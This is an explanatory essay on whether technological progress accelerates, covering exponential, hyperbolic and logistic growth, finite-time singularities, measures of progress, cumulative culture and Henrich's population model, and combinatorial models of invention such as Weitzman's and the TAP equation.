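# Accelerating Technological Progress and the Idea of a Singularity

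## What does it mean to say that technology is accelerating?

Accelerating technological change is the idea that technology improves faster and faster, so that people today see more technological change in ten years than their distant ancestors saw in a thousand. The usual explanation is a feedback loop in which people make new tools and ideas out of the ones they already have, and the more they have, the easier it is to make the next ones. Some writers think this process must reach an end point. Since the 1950s, a number of them have called it a "singularity", a word they took from mathematics and physics.

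In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) expected the 21st century to bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 pace. That figure is hard to interpret without first defining "accelerating", which can mean any of three patterns of growth with very different consequences.

Suppose a single number, A, could represent the level of technology. "Accelerating" can mean that A rises by more each year than it did the year before. The square numbers 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 accelerate in this sense, because they rise by 3, 5, 7 and then 9. But their percentage growth slows, from 300% to 125%, then 78%, then 56%.

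It can also mean that A grows by a constant percentage. Ed Felten, a computer scientist, uses a bank account as the example in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*. At 1% a year the balance doubles in about 70 years, and the interest payments get bigger only because the balance does. Felten argues that such growth is very common and has no strange dynamics.

Or the percentage growth rate itself can rise, say from 1% a year to 2% and then to 4%. This is a much stronger claim. Of the three kinds of growth, only this one can make a quantity infinite by a definite date.

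People switch between these meanings, sometimes within a page. Kurzweil writes that technological change is exponential, which is the constant-percentage claim, and then adds that the rate of exponential growth is itself growing. His evidence for the second claim is a set of 49 calculators and computers from across the 20th century. Computer speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote the essay. These doubling times correspond to growth of roughly 26%, 41% and 100% a year.

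Felten writes in a Princeton CITP post that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in a comment on the post, writing that population once grew at 0.001% a year, then at 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. He granted that world output has grown roughly exponentially since 1950, so part of the disagreement is about how far back to look.

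### Three growth curves

The patterns are easiest to tell apart by how fast A grows at each level it reaches. Mathematicians write dA/dt for the amount A is gaining per year at a given moment. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that economists often use equations of the form dA/dt = kAʳ, where k is a constant and the power r sets how strongly A feeds back on its own growth. If r is 0, A gains the same amount every year. If r is ½, A grows like the square numbers. The important boundary is at r = 1, where growth is exponential.

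Exponential growth is the case r = 1:

dA/dt = kA, which gives A = A₀e^(kt),

where A₀ is the starting value and e is about 2.718. The percentage rate is always k, so the doubling time, the time A takes to double, never changes. It equals 0.693 divided by k, or roughly 70 divided by the percentage. Start at 1 with k = 0.02, meaning 2% a year, and A reaches 2 around year 35, 4 around year 69 and 8 around year 104.

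Hyperbolic growth is what happens when r is greater than 1. With r = 2 and the same starting point,

dA/dt = 0.02A², which gives A = 1/(1 − 0.02t).

Now the growth rate is 0.02 times A. It starts at 2%, rises to 4% when A has doubled, and reaches 8% when A has doubled again. The first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5 and the one after that 6.25, and at year 50 the formula divides by zero.

Logistic growth, the S-curve, adds a ceiling K to the exponential:

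dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K).

While A is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the equation is almost the exponential one. As A approaches K, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth slows to a stop. With k = 0.02 and a ceiling of K = 100, A starts out growing at 1.98% a year, reaches 50 around year 230, and then approaches 100 more and more slowly.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic, ceiling 100 |
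|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| 25 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 1.64 |
| 40 | 2.23 | 5.00 | 2.20 |
| 49 | 2.66 | 50.0 | 2.62 |
| 50 | 2.72 | infinite | 2.67 |
| 100 | 7.39 | no value | 6.95 |
| 230 | 99.5 | no value | 50.1 |
| 400 | 2,981 | no value | 96.8 |

For the first five years, the three columns agree to within about 1%. No measure of technology is nearly that precise, so someone living through those years could not tell which curve technology was following. The hyperbola diverges from the other two within a few decades. The exponential and the logistic stay within 2% of each other for half a century, even though only the logistic has a limit, at 100.

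Whether the logistic column accelerates also depends on the meaning chosen. Its yearly steps keep getting bigger until about year 230, so it accelerates for more than two centuries by the larger-steps meaning, even though its percentage rate falls from the first day.

How the curves look depends on the graph. On a linear plot, where equal distances up the page stand for equal amounts, all three curves bend upwards at first and are hard to tell apart by eye. The exponential seems to lie flat and then shoot up, and people often call the apparent corner its "knee". The logistic eventually levels off to form an S shape, while the hyperbola rises without limit as it approaches year 50.

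On a plot with a logarithmic vertical axis, equal distances represent equal multiplications, so the gap from 1 to 10 is the same as the gap from 10 to 100. Exponential growth becomes a straight line, and a faster rate makes the line steeper. Logistic growth begins as a nearly straight line and then flattens out. Hyperbolic growth still curves upwards and still goes to infinity at year 50. An upward bend is therefore the usual sign of a rising percentage rate. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, plotted estimates of world population and output this way and found such a bend in both. Kurzweil found one in the computer data.

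### Infinity at a definite date

A finite-time singularity is the date at which a growth formula gives an infinite value. In the example, dA/dt = 0.02A², which rearranges to dA/A² = 0.02 dt. Integrating both sides gives −1/A = 0.02t + C. Since A is 1 at the start, C is −1, and so A = 1/(1 − 0.02t). The denominator reaches zero at t = 50, so the singularity occurs then. Smith and Moore (2004) set the general case as a classroom exercise in *World Population Growth*.

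Adding up the doubling times gives the same answer. The sum 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + ... approaches 50, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years, and A passes every finite value before year 50. After year 50, the formula gives negative numbers, which make no sense as levels of technology.

The date of the singularity depends on the starting value as well as the equation. If the starting value is 2 instead of 1, the singularity comes at year 25 instead of year 50. Even a 10% error in the starting value, 1.1 instead of 1, moves it to about year 45. Any date estimated from real data is subject to the same sensitivity.

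A rising percentage growth rate is necessary for a singularity, but it isn't enough. Ord gives the example of a quantity that grows 10% in one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continues, the quantity eventually outgrows every exponential, but its growth rate in any given month is still finite and the quantity never becomes infinite. Double exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially, is faster still but also has no singularity. Kurzweil claims to see double exponential growth in the history of computing, and accepts that its growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large".

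Economists distinguish between two kinds of growth explosion. In a 2017 paper on AI and economic growth, Aghion, Jones and Jones use "Type I" for growth rates that rise without limit but stay finite at every moment, and "Type II" for infinite output in finite time. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* also lists a milder possibility, in which the growth rate rises once and then settles. Their example is the Industrial Revolution, which raised world growth from near zero to over 2% a year. On a logarithmic plot, such a change looks like a straight line joined to a steeper one. While the change is happening, the plot bends upward, as it would in an explosion.

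Ord adds a physical reason to doubt that a Type II explosion could reach infinity in finite time. The equations above treat feedback as continuous, but each round of real feedback takes time, because someone or something has to design the better machine, build it and put it to work. If the rule of the hyperbolic example is applied once a year instead of continuously, so that A grows by 0.02A² each year, then A is only about 18 at year 50, where the continuous formula gives infinity. By year 56 it has passed 7,000, but however fast it grows, it is finite in every year.

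For a true singularity, the rounds of the loop have to get shorter fast enough that their total time is finite. If the rounds take 1 year, then ½, then ¼, and so on, infinitely many of them fit into two years. If they take 1 year, then ½, then ⅓, then ¼, and so on, the total time grows without limit and there is no singularity, however much each round adds. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that any real loop could shrink towards zero like this, and I find no reason in the simpler equations to expect it.

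Few people who use these formulas expect a real quantity to become infinite. Johansen and Sornette call singularities "mathematical idealisations" and treat the date as a warning that a fundamental change of regime is on the way. Ord makes the more modest point that a hyperbola can describe part of a process well and then stop fitting, just as an exponential can turn out to be the beginning of an S-curve. The example suggests why the date is a poor guide to when the fit will fail. If the real ceiling were 100, the hyperbola could hold until the middle of year 49, but with a ceiling of 5 it would have to fail by year 40.

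### What people measure

The discussion so far has assumed a number A for the level of technology. No such number exists, so people use proxies, and each also reflects things other than technology.

Population is one of the measures of technological progress with the longest records. It is used because farming, medicine and better tools raise the number of people the Earth can support. But population growth can also slow because people choose to have fewer children, even if technology keeps improving. Johansen and Sornette put the peak of world population growth at 2.1% a year, in 1970, but that alone doesn't establish that technology began to slow then.

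Output per person, the value of what an economy produces divided by the number of people in it, comes closer to what most people mean by progress. But it also rises when workers get more schooling or more of the existing kinds of machines, and it does not count improvements that nobody pays for.

Patent counts measure invention more directly, but many inventions are never patented. Clancy, in *Can we learn about innovation from patent data?*, describes studies that looked for patents matching entries or winners in innovation competitions. Most studies found patents for only 10–30% of the inventions, though one Japanese study found them for nearly all prize winners. The matching probably misses some patents, but Clancy is fairly sure that the true share is under half. Patent counts also depend on the office that grants them. US grants fell in the 1970s, which could be mistaken for a slump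 in invention, but Griliches (1990), in *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators*, traced the fall to tight budgets at the Patent Office. He still thought patents were a unique resource for studying technical change, which seems fair given the alternatives.

Computing per dollar is a much cleaner measure. Kurzweil prefers it to the number of transistors on a chip because it also captures improvements in computer design. But it describes only one technology, and the rest of the economy need not improve at the same pace. Aghion and colleagues compare Colossus, a British codebreaking machine of 1943, with the fastest supercomputer of 2016 and find that the later machine is about a hundred billion times faster. They note that economic growth did not accelerate over the same period. Their explanation is that output is limited by whatever is essential and hard to improve, such as power plants,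 whose efficiency has risen only modestly.

Lists of milestones are meant to cover everything from the first cells to the internet and to measure how the gaps between great events shrink, but somebody has to choose the events. In 1949 the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* listed the seven greatest inventions, including the control of fire, writing and tinned food, and conceded that other people's lists all differed widely.

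The shape of the curve for AI test scores can also depend on the choice of scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players. Elo is logarithmic, so every 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. The same programs have therefore improved exponentially when measured by those odds, and neither description is wrong.

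A finite-time singularity is harder to remove by changing the scale. If A goes to infinity at year 50, so does its logarithm. The exception is when one measure has a ceiling and the other does not. For example, a system that gets 90% of its tasks right fails about once in 10 tasks, and at 99% it fails about once in 100. At 100% it never fails, so the average number of tasks between failures is infinite. Ord compares this with the "time horizon" published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon tracks the length of task a system can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do it. If it ever went to infinity, the system would be perfectly reliable on the kind of tasks METR uses, but there could still be many other tasks it could not do.

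## How do people build on one another's ideas?

The feedback loop behind accelerating technology begins with people learning from each other. Anthropologists use the term cumulative culture for knowledge that people pass on and improve over generations until no one person could have invented it alone. *The archaeology of climate change* gives stone tools as an example. The earliest toolmakers struck flakes off a stone. Over many generations, people added steps until they were making projectile weapons by long procedures that combined several materials.

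Someone learning to make fishing nets first has to copy the existing method well enough to make a net that holds. Then someone changes the method, deliberately or by accident, and catches more fish. Neighbours notice and switch to the new method, and their children learn it as the ordinary way to make a net. Later, someone may combine the net with something else, such as a boat, and people start improving the combination.

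The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared cumulative culture to a ratchet, a wheel that turns only forwards. Improvements move it forwards, and faithful copying stops it from slipping back. *Eureka!*, a review of research on innovation, uses the term "cultural ratcheting" for how people refine their predecessors' designs and correct the flaws. In an experiment in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, some players of a computer game could see exactly which resources others had combined to make an item, and they easily made it themselves. Other players had to work out the missing combinations. How much the players could see strongly affected how much knowledge built up.

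Archaeologists disagree about when people began to accumulate knowledge by building on one another's ideas. In 2024 Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault compared the number of steps that went into making stone tools over the past 3.3 million years. They put the start of cumulative culture at around 600,000 years ago, because that is when toolmaking began to clearly take more steps than untrained people manage in flaking experiments. But little except stone survives from so long ago, and people could have been accumulating knowledge about plants or wood well before it affected their stone tools.

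### The collective brain

Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, argue that societies invent things roughly the way brains think. They hold that an invention comes from many people copying, varying and combining what others know, and doesn't depend on any particular genius, just as a thought doesn't depend on any particular neuron. Some of this knowledge exists only in the group, because different people know different parts of it. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* explains that people can arrive at something new when they later combine those parts.

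Muthukrishna and Henrich trace inventions to luck, small improvements and recombination, which means combining existing technologies into a new one. At least 22 people had made incandescent light bulbs before Edison and Swan, who usually get the credit. Charles Goodyear discovered how to harden rubber when some touched a hot stove, but he had already learned from a rubber company what problem needed solving. Darwin and Wallace arrived separately at natural selection after reading the same essays by Malthus and travelling among islands.

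These stories make it plausible that most inventors are replaceable. They are weaker evidence that recombination is the main reason, since facing the same problem may also lead two people to the same discovery. Muthukrishna and Henrich acknowledge that they rely on case studies and that nobody has systematically analysed a random set of innovations.

If they are right, a society should invent more when more people exchange ideas, when people copy more accurately, and when there is more variety to choose from. Henrich had already combined these three factors in one equation.

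### Why the number of learners could matter

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) imagined a population in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person, such as the best arrow maker. Most end up less skilled than the person they copied, but a few end up better through a lucky mistake or a successful experiment. The next generation then copies the best of those few.

Whether the average skill rises or falls depends on how far a typical learner falls short of the expert (α) and how widely the learners' results are spread (β). Henrich described the results with the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long upper tail. If the expert's skill is z, the curve peaks at z − α and its average is z − α + 0.577β.

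In a population whose skills follow this curve, the expert can be expected to stand β ln N above the average, where ln is the natural logarithm. So copying the expert instead of an average person gains β ln N, and imperfect copying then takes away α − 0.577β. The change in average skill per generation is therefore

change = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

Skill improves only if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). Below that number, the lucky learners are too rare to make up for the losses. The threshold rises steeply with the difficulty of the skill, as two invented examples show:

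| | Easier skill, α = 6β | Harder skill, α = 8β |
|---|---|---|
| Learners needed to avoid decline | about 230 | about 1,670 |
| Change per generation, 4,000 learners | +2.9β | +0.9β |
| Change per generation, 1,000 learners | +1.5β | −0.5β |

If this population shrinks from 4,000 learners to 1,000, it keeps improving the easier skill, though more slowly, and starts to lose the harder one. Henrich used the same fall in numbers to explain how a society could make better stone tools while its more complex technology deteriorated.

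A larger β helps because when learners make different mistakes, the next generation has more to choose from, so some disagreement about how to make an arrow is useful. Adding learners also helps, but each one adds less than the last because the benefit grows with the logarithm of their number. Going from 10,000 learners to 100,000 adds only as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

### Tasmania's toolkit

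Henrich studied Tasmania, which the economist Michael Kremer had also used when comparing isolated regions. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. About 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. Henrich estimated that only about 800 of them were potential learners of any one skill, after leaving out children, older people and those of the other sex.

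The Tasmanians' whole toolkit had about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and several kinds of net. Some of the difference seems to come from Tasmanians losing tools they once had. At a site called Rocky Cape, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and 15 for every bone tool 4,000 years ago. Fish bones disappeared from the record around 3,800 years ago, and bone tools about 3,500 years ago. Meanwhile, the stone tools became smaller and finer.

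One rival explanation is that the Tasmanians gave up tools that were not worth making in their cold maritime climate. Henrich responded by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, where the climate is harsher. Foragers there hunted seals, as the Tasmanians did, but they also had nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing. They made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven tools. There were also more of them than there were Tasmanians, as the model requires, though a comparison of two places cannot rule out other causes.

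The evidence for these losses is weaker than it first appears. Another archaeologist has suggested that the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich replied that fishing would then count as "never evolved" rather than "lost", which would be just as puzzling. That is a fair point about the small toolkit, but if the Tasmanians never fished, fishing can no longer serve as the most striking example of decline.

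In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) write that bone points are the only artefacts the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes, which were harder, though Henrich disputes the quality of the canoes, calling them crude where Vaesen and colleagues call them seaworthy. But if bone points really were among the simpler things the Tasmanians made, Henrich's model wrongly predicts that they would be among the last to disappear.

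In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues answered the critique but left Tasmania for a separate paper, arguing that little in the theory depends on one example. Tasmania still shows that a society can lose a technology and go without it for thousands of years, but it is weak evidence that a shortage of learners caused the loss.

### Do larger populations have better tools?

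Vaesen and colleagues also objected to the assumption that everyone copies the best person. In small societies, children seem to learn mostly from their parents. In simulations where people copied only a parent, or only the most common method, larger populations had no advantage in skill.

Henrich and colleagues pointed out that the 2004 paper had already considered a mixture. Suppose people copy the expert a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise. The change in skill becomes

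change = p[−α + β(0.577 + ln N)].

If p is 0.2, skill improves or declines at a fifth of the speed, but the threshold stays the same. The advantage of numbers disappears only when p is zero. Henrich and colleagues also cited evidence that people start with their parents' methods and then switch when they see someone do better. Aka foragers in central Africa, for instance, learn from great hunters. The reply seems convincing on this point, because the model needs only some learners to seek out experts.

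Records of actual toolkits fit the theory less well. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that had tested population size alongside a rival explanation, such as the risk that food would run short. Two found that larger populations had more complex toolkits, one among 10 groups of fishers and farmers in Oceania and the other among 45 small-scale food-producing societies on several continents. The other six found no such relationship once they allowed for the rival explanations, and in four of them only environmental risk mattered.

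Even the two positive results have another possible explanation. Larger societies tend to have specialists, such as blacksmiths, who get more practice than someone who has to make everything. Specialists could produce a complex toolkit even though fewer people know each skill. Specialization may also make knowledge easier to lose. In the model in *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword*, dividing people into guilds can make a culture more complex while making losses more likely.

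Henrich and colleagues reply that the studies measured the wrong population. The theory concerns how many people share information, and a small band that often meets its neighbours may belong to a very large pool of learners. Conversely, *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* shows that the effective population can be far smaller than the head count when many people learn from one person. A census is therefore a poor test of the theory, but unless researchers measure contact between groups independently, it is hard to see what result could count against it.

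Another difficulty is that people mean different things by "complexity". *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* found that some models define it by how useful a trait is, others by how hard it is to copy, and others by how many parts it has. A fishing net could rank as more complex than a long ritual song under one definition and less complex under another. *The archaeology of climate change* finds that researchers still pay too little attention to measuring changes in the artefacts.

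The evidence that population size matters is stronger for farmers than for foragers. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, examined 40 farming and herding groups and found that the larger groups had more kinds of tools and more complex tools. Muthukrishna and Henrich report a similar pattern in modern cities, where a city twice the size tends to produce more than twice as many new patents. But inventive people also move to big cities, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the difference comes from living among more people.

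### Experiments with small groups

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can choose the size of a group. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes one of the best known, which Maxime Derex and colleagues ran in 2013. They divided 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each student watched a demonstration of how to make an arrowhead or a fishing net, then tried 15 times to draw one in a computer game. In larger groups, tools were less likely to deteriorate and more likely to improve. Groups of 8 and 16 matched or beat the demonstration, but groups of 16 did about as well as groups of 8.

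Andersson and Read (2014) reanalysed the same data in *Group size and cultural complexity* and concluded that larger groups had done worse. The experiment is weak evidence on its own because researchers have interpreted its results so differently.

In *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, Kempe and Mesoudi (2014) gave a puzzle to successive "generations" of participants, each of which saw the previous generation's work. The number of pieces solved rose over the generations when people saw three half-finished puzzles, but not when they saw one.

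Muthukrishna and other colleagues ran a similar study in 2014 with image editing and knot tying. Participants could learn from either one or five members of the previous generation. Those with five became more skilled at editing images over time. They mostly copied the best performer but also picked up techniques from the next best. The knot-tying experiment began with a generation of experts. Skill then declined, and it fell faster and to a lower level when learners had fewer people to copy. This experiment is the closest thing to a laboratory version of the decline Henrich proposed for Tasmania.

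Not every task gives this result. Experiments with paper planes have found no benefit from seeing more of other people's designs. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues also found no benefit from a larger population, and in *Reply to Martens* (2019) they suggest that numbers may help only when other conditions are right. One likely condition is that the task is difficult, since four more examples add little if a person can learn it from one. All of these experiments also involve a few people learning for a short time, while Henrich's model concerns hundreds or thousands of people over many generations.

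More contact can even do harm. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) asked students to find a cure for an imaginary virus. The 144 students worked in groups of six and had six ingredients, according to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?* The most effective cures required two intermediate discoveries. In some groups, all six members could always see one another's solutions. The researchers divided each of the other groups into three pairs, according to Electronic Specifier's *More connectivity does not always lead to more complex technology*.

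ASU News' *The pitfalls of knowing more* (2016) reports that 58% of the partly connected groups found the most complex cures, while none of the fully connected groups did. If the 24 groups were split evenly between the two kinds, that is 7 out of 12 against 0 out of 12. A difference that large would turn up by chance only about once in 200 tries.

This is probably because people who can all see each other's work soon copy the same promising solution. If someone finds A first, everyone starts improving A and nobody looks for B. Separate pairs are more likely to explore different directions and find both between them. They still need some contact, or each pair would have to make both discoveries by itself. In terms of Henrich's model, too much contact reduces β, the variety among learners, and the loss can outweigh the benefits of contact. Muthukrishna and Henrich accept that there is probably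 an ideal amount of contact, but they think real societies are still well below it, because even now most people never meet or hear from one another.

### Counting combinations in patents

The virus game was designed so that players had to combine discoveries. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) used US patents from 1790 to 2010 to find out how often real inventors do so. Patent examiners label every invention with one or more codes for the technologies that make it new. There are about 161,000 codes, some as specific as the use of superconductors above a certain temperature for measuring or testing physical properties.

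The method is easy to follow with a small example. Suppose the first patent has code A and the second has codes A and B. If a third patent also has A and B, it reuses an existing combination. If a fourth has C, D and E, and no earlier patent had exactly that set, it counts as a new combination. (Under this rule, a new code on its own counts as a new combination too.)

Youn and colleagues found that 77% of the patents had at least two codes. Nearly half of those from the 19th century had only one, but that share has since fallen to about 12%. About 60% of patents introduced a new combination and about 40% reused an old one, a split that stayed nearly constant for almost two centuries.

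New codes became much rarer after about 1870, while patents and combinations kept growing. Youn and colleagues conclude that inventors now work almost entirely by combining existing technologies. But the way the Patent Office assigns codes may exaggerate the slowdown. When it creates a code, it also adds it to any older patents that fit. A technology that examiners recognised only in 1950 can therefore appear in the data as an invention of 1860, and some recent technologies may not have their own codes yet.

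A new combination also doesn't have to be a great leap. Patent codes belong to 474 broad classes, and in recent years about half of the patents with several codes have had them all in one class, up from about 30% in the decades after the Second World War. Even in the patent for recombinant DNA, a founding technique of genetic engineering, 20 of the 24 codes were in a single class. So the 60% figure includes many modest variations, as well as breakthroughs that combine closely related things.

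Fink and Teimouri (2019), in *The mathematical structure of innovation*, asked which combinations are worth keeping as parts for later inventions. They treated English words as technologies made of letters, recipes as technologies made of ingredients, and drug therapies as technologies made of individual drugs. For each combination, they calculated whether having it ready-made would let someone with a limited number of parts make more things. Most combinations would not help. Among ingredients, fewer than 10,000 of about 65 million combinations did. Between 97% and 99% of the helpful combinations were already complete words, recipes or therapies. This fits the idea that finished inventions make good building blocks, though words and recipes are quite different from technologies such as engines, and the calculation doesn't show that inventors worked this way.

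People accumulate knowledge by building on one another's work, and sometimes lose it, but neither fact means that progress has to speed up. In Henrich's equation, a population of constant size gains the same amount of skill in every generation, so skill rises in a straight line. If skills also become harder to copy as they improve, the gains shrink, and skill levels off at the level that population can sustain. If the population grows by a constant percentage, ln N rises by equal steps, and so does the gain in skill per generation. Skill then accelerates, but more slowly than in exponential growth. The patent data don't show that progress has to speed up either, because inventors could keep putting new combinations into 60% of their patents whether the number of patents was rising, steady or falling. For percentage growth to speed up, better technology would have to support more inventors,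 or each new idea would have to make the next ones easier to find.

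## Does recombining ideas make progress accelerate?

Ten items can form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more. Twenty items can form 190 pairs and 1,048,555 combinations, so going from ten items to twenty multiplies the pairs by about four and the combinations by about a thousand. In general, n items can form n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ − n − 1 combinations.

Invention has never grown nearly as fast as the number of possible combinations of existing inventions, even though most inventions combine older ones and can become parts of later ones. The economist Paul Romer noted in 1993 that the ingredients of a children's chemistry set can form more combinations than there are atoms in the universe.

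One reason is that most combinations are useless. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, the economist Charles Jones (2022) writes that George Akerlof reportedly asked at one of Romer's early seminars whether most of the combinations weren't "like chicken ice cream". Drugs give some idea of how few combinations are useful. The combination therapies that Fink and Teimouri studied use 901 drugs, which could form 405,450 pairs, but there are only 1,363 known combination therapies, including those with three or more drugs.

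A low success rate can't be the whole explanation, though. If only one combination in a million works, twenty items give about one useful combination, thirty give about a thousand and forty give about a million. The low rate only delays the explosion, so something else must also hold invention back. People who model invention disagree about what it is.

### Too many ideas to test

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compared invention to an agricultural research station crossing existing plant varieties to get better ones. As the essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* explains, two existing ideas in his model can produce a new one, but only if someone puts enough research into the pair and gets lucky. Weitzman concluded that people's capacity to develop ideas ultimately limits growth, because there are always plenty of possible ideas.

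A simple example shows why the number of combinations stops mattering. Suppose people start with 100 ideas and can test 1,000 pairs a year, and one test in 100 produces a new idea. They gain ten ideas a year:

| Year | Ideas | Possible pairs | Pairs not yet tested | Growth in ideas per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4,950 | 4,950 | 10% |
| 10 | 200 | 19,900 | 9,900 | 5% |
| 20 | 300 | 44,850 | 24,850 | 3.3% |

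The backlog of untested pairs keeps growing, but nobody has time to test more of them, so the number of new ideas stays at ten a year. The total number of ideas therefore grows by a smaller percentage each year.

Now suppose society spends a fixed share of its income on testing, and its income rises in proportion to the number of ideas. The number of tests then rises in proportion too, and ideas grow exponentially. The backlog makes no difference here either. Jones found it "somewhat disappointing and puzzling" that combinations matter so little to growth in a model built on them.

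Both results depend on the cost of a test staying the same. Growth would be slower if tests became more expensive as technology advanced, and it could accelerate if their cost fell far and fast enough. Weitzman's argument doesn't rule out an explosion, but it shows that an abundance of combinations isn't enough by itself to produce one.

### Old inventions drop out of use

Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, left out the cost of testing and asked how long inventions stay useful as parts. In their simplest model, any two inventions are equally likely to combine. The number of new inventions per year is then proportional to the square of the number N that already exist:

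dN/dt = μN²,

where μ is a constant, so growth is hyperbolic.

They then made older inventions less likely to serve as parts. In one version, the chance of reusing an invention falls as a power, γ, of the number of inventions that have come after it. If γ is ½, an invention with 10,000 successors is a tenth as likely to become part of the next invention as one with 100 successors. When each new invention combines k older ones, the equation becomes

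dN/dt = constant × N^(k(1 − γ)).

There is a singularity only if the power, k(1 − γ), is greater than 1. With pairs and no ageing (γ = 0), the power is 2. With pairs and γ = 0.5, the power is 1 and growth is exponential. If γ rises to 0.6, the power falls to 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential. But if each invention has three parts, γ = 0.6 gives a power of 1.2, so there is a singularity.

That last result is odd, because needing more parts usually makes an invention harder. It happens because a larger k means more possible combinations, while inventors find and test them without using extra resources. Adding Weitzman's limit would remove much of this advantage.

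Solé and colleagues also tried a version in which an invention's chance of being reused halves each time a fixed number of later inventions appears, roughly 350,000 in their illustration. At first, when almost everything is recent, growth is close to hyperbolic. Later, old inventions become useless as fast as new ones appear, so the number of usable parts stops rising. Inventors then produce the same number of inventions every year, and there is no singularity. Someone with only the early data could easily mistake this for growth heading towards infinity.

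The patent evidence Jones cites doesn't settle which kind of ageing is more realistic. Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas found that over 80% of all technologies ever developed still appear in new patents. Old technologies therefore last a long time, but γ measures how often people use them, and a technology that appears once a year counts towards the 80% as much as one that appears every day.

Solé and colleagues fitted their simple hyperbola to US patents since 1980 and got a singularity in 2027, but there are good reasons not to trust that date. Over the record from 1835 to 2010, the power of N fell from about 1 during the industrial revolution to about ½ for most of the next century, and rose well above 1 only at the end. Solé and colleagues acknowledged that it is hard to decide which part of the record to use. Their fit also implied that patents per year would roughly quadruple between 2010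 and 2019. In the series that Jones plots, US grants reached 390,000 in 2019, less than double the 2010 number.

### A long plateau, then an explosion

The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for the things people could make next out of what they have now. Nobody could have built a space shuttle before there were rockets, for example. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2023), in *The TAP equation*, studied an equation based on this idea. (TAP stands for "theory of the adjacent possible".) The simplest version is

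M(next step) = M(1 − μ) + α(2ᴹ − M − 1).

M is the number of different things that exist, and μ is now the share of them that disappears at each step. The second bracket is the number of combinations of two or more of them, and α is the share of these combinations that people turn into new things.

If people make every possible combination at each step and nothing disappears, two things become 3, then 7, then 127, and then about 10³⁸. If they make only 1% of the combinations, the number of things takes 85 steps to pass ten billion, and if they make 0.01%, it takes 7,800. In both cases, the number barely changes for most of that time and then rises sharply.

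The explosion is so sudden because each new thing at least doubles the number of combinations, so each one arrives in at most half the time the previous one took. If the steps could keep getting shorter without limit, infinitely many things would appear in a finite time, just as in hyperbolic growth, where each doubling takes less time than the last.

Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman had already studied a version in which things appear and disappear at random, in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019). They proved that the number of things must either fall to zero or become infinite in a finite time. One of their examples starts with ten things, and nothing disappears. In each unit of time, each thing has a 1% chance of giving rise to a new one, each pair has a 0.01% chance, each group of three has a 0.0001% chance, and so on. The number becomes infinite after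 about 242 units of time on average, with a standard deviation of 12. If we smooth out the randomness, there are roughly 30 things at time 100, 120 at time 200 and 270 at time 230, and the number becomes infinite at about time 237.

Letting things disappear delays the explosion but doesn't prevent it, unless they disappear fast enough to wipe everything out. Cortês and colleagues started with two things and α = 1%, for which the critical rate of loss is 0.5% per step. At a rate of 1%, everything eventually disappears. At 0.4999%, just below the critical rate, the explosion still happens, but after 686 steps instead of 85.

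They also considered a version in which people can improve a single thing without combining it with anything. If these improvements add 1% to the number of things at each step and combinations succeed only one time in a million, growth is almost perfectly exponential for about 210 steps. Then, with only about 17 things, combinations take over and the number explodes, with no sign of this in the earlier curve.

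Steel and colleagues see the same pattern in the history of tools. By their estimate, there were perhaps a dozen kinds of tool 2.6 million years ago, several hundred by 15,000 years ago, thousands in ancient Mesopotamia and billions today. But these estimates are very rough, and ordinary exponential growth also looks like this on a linear graph.

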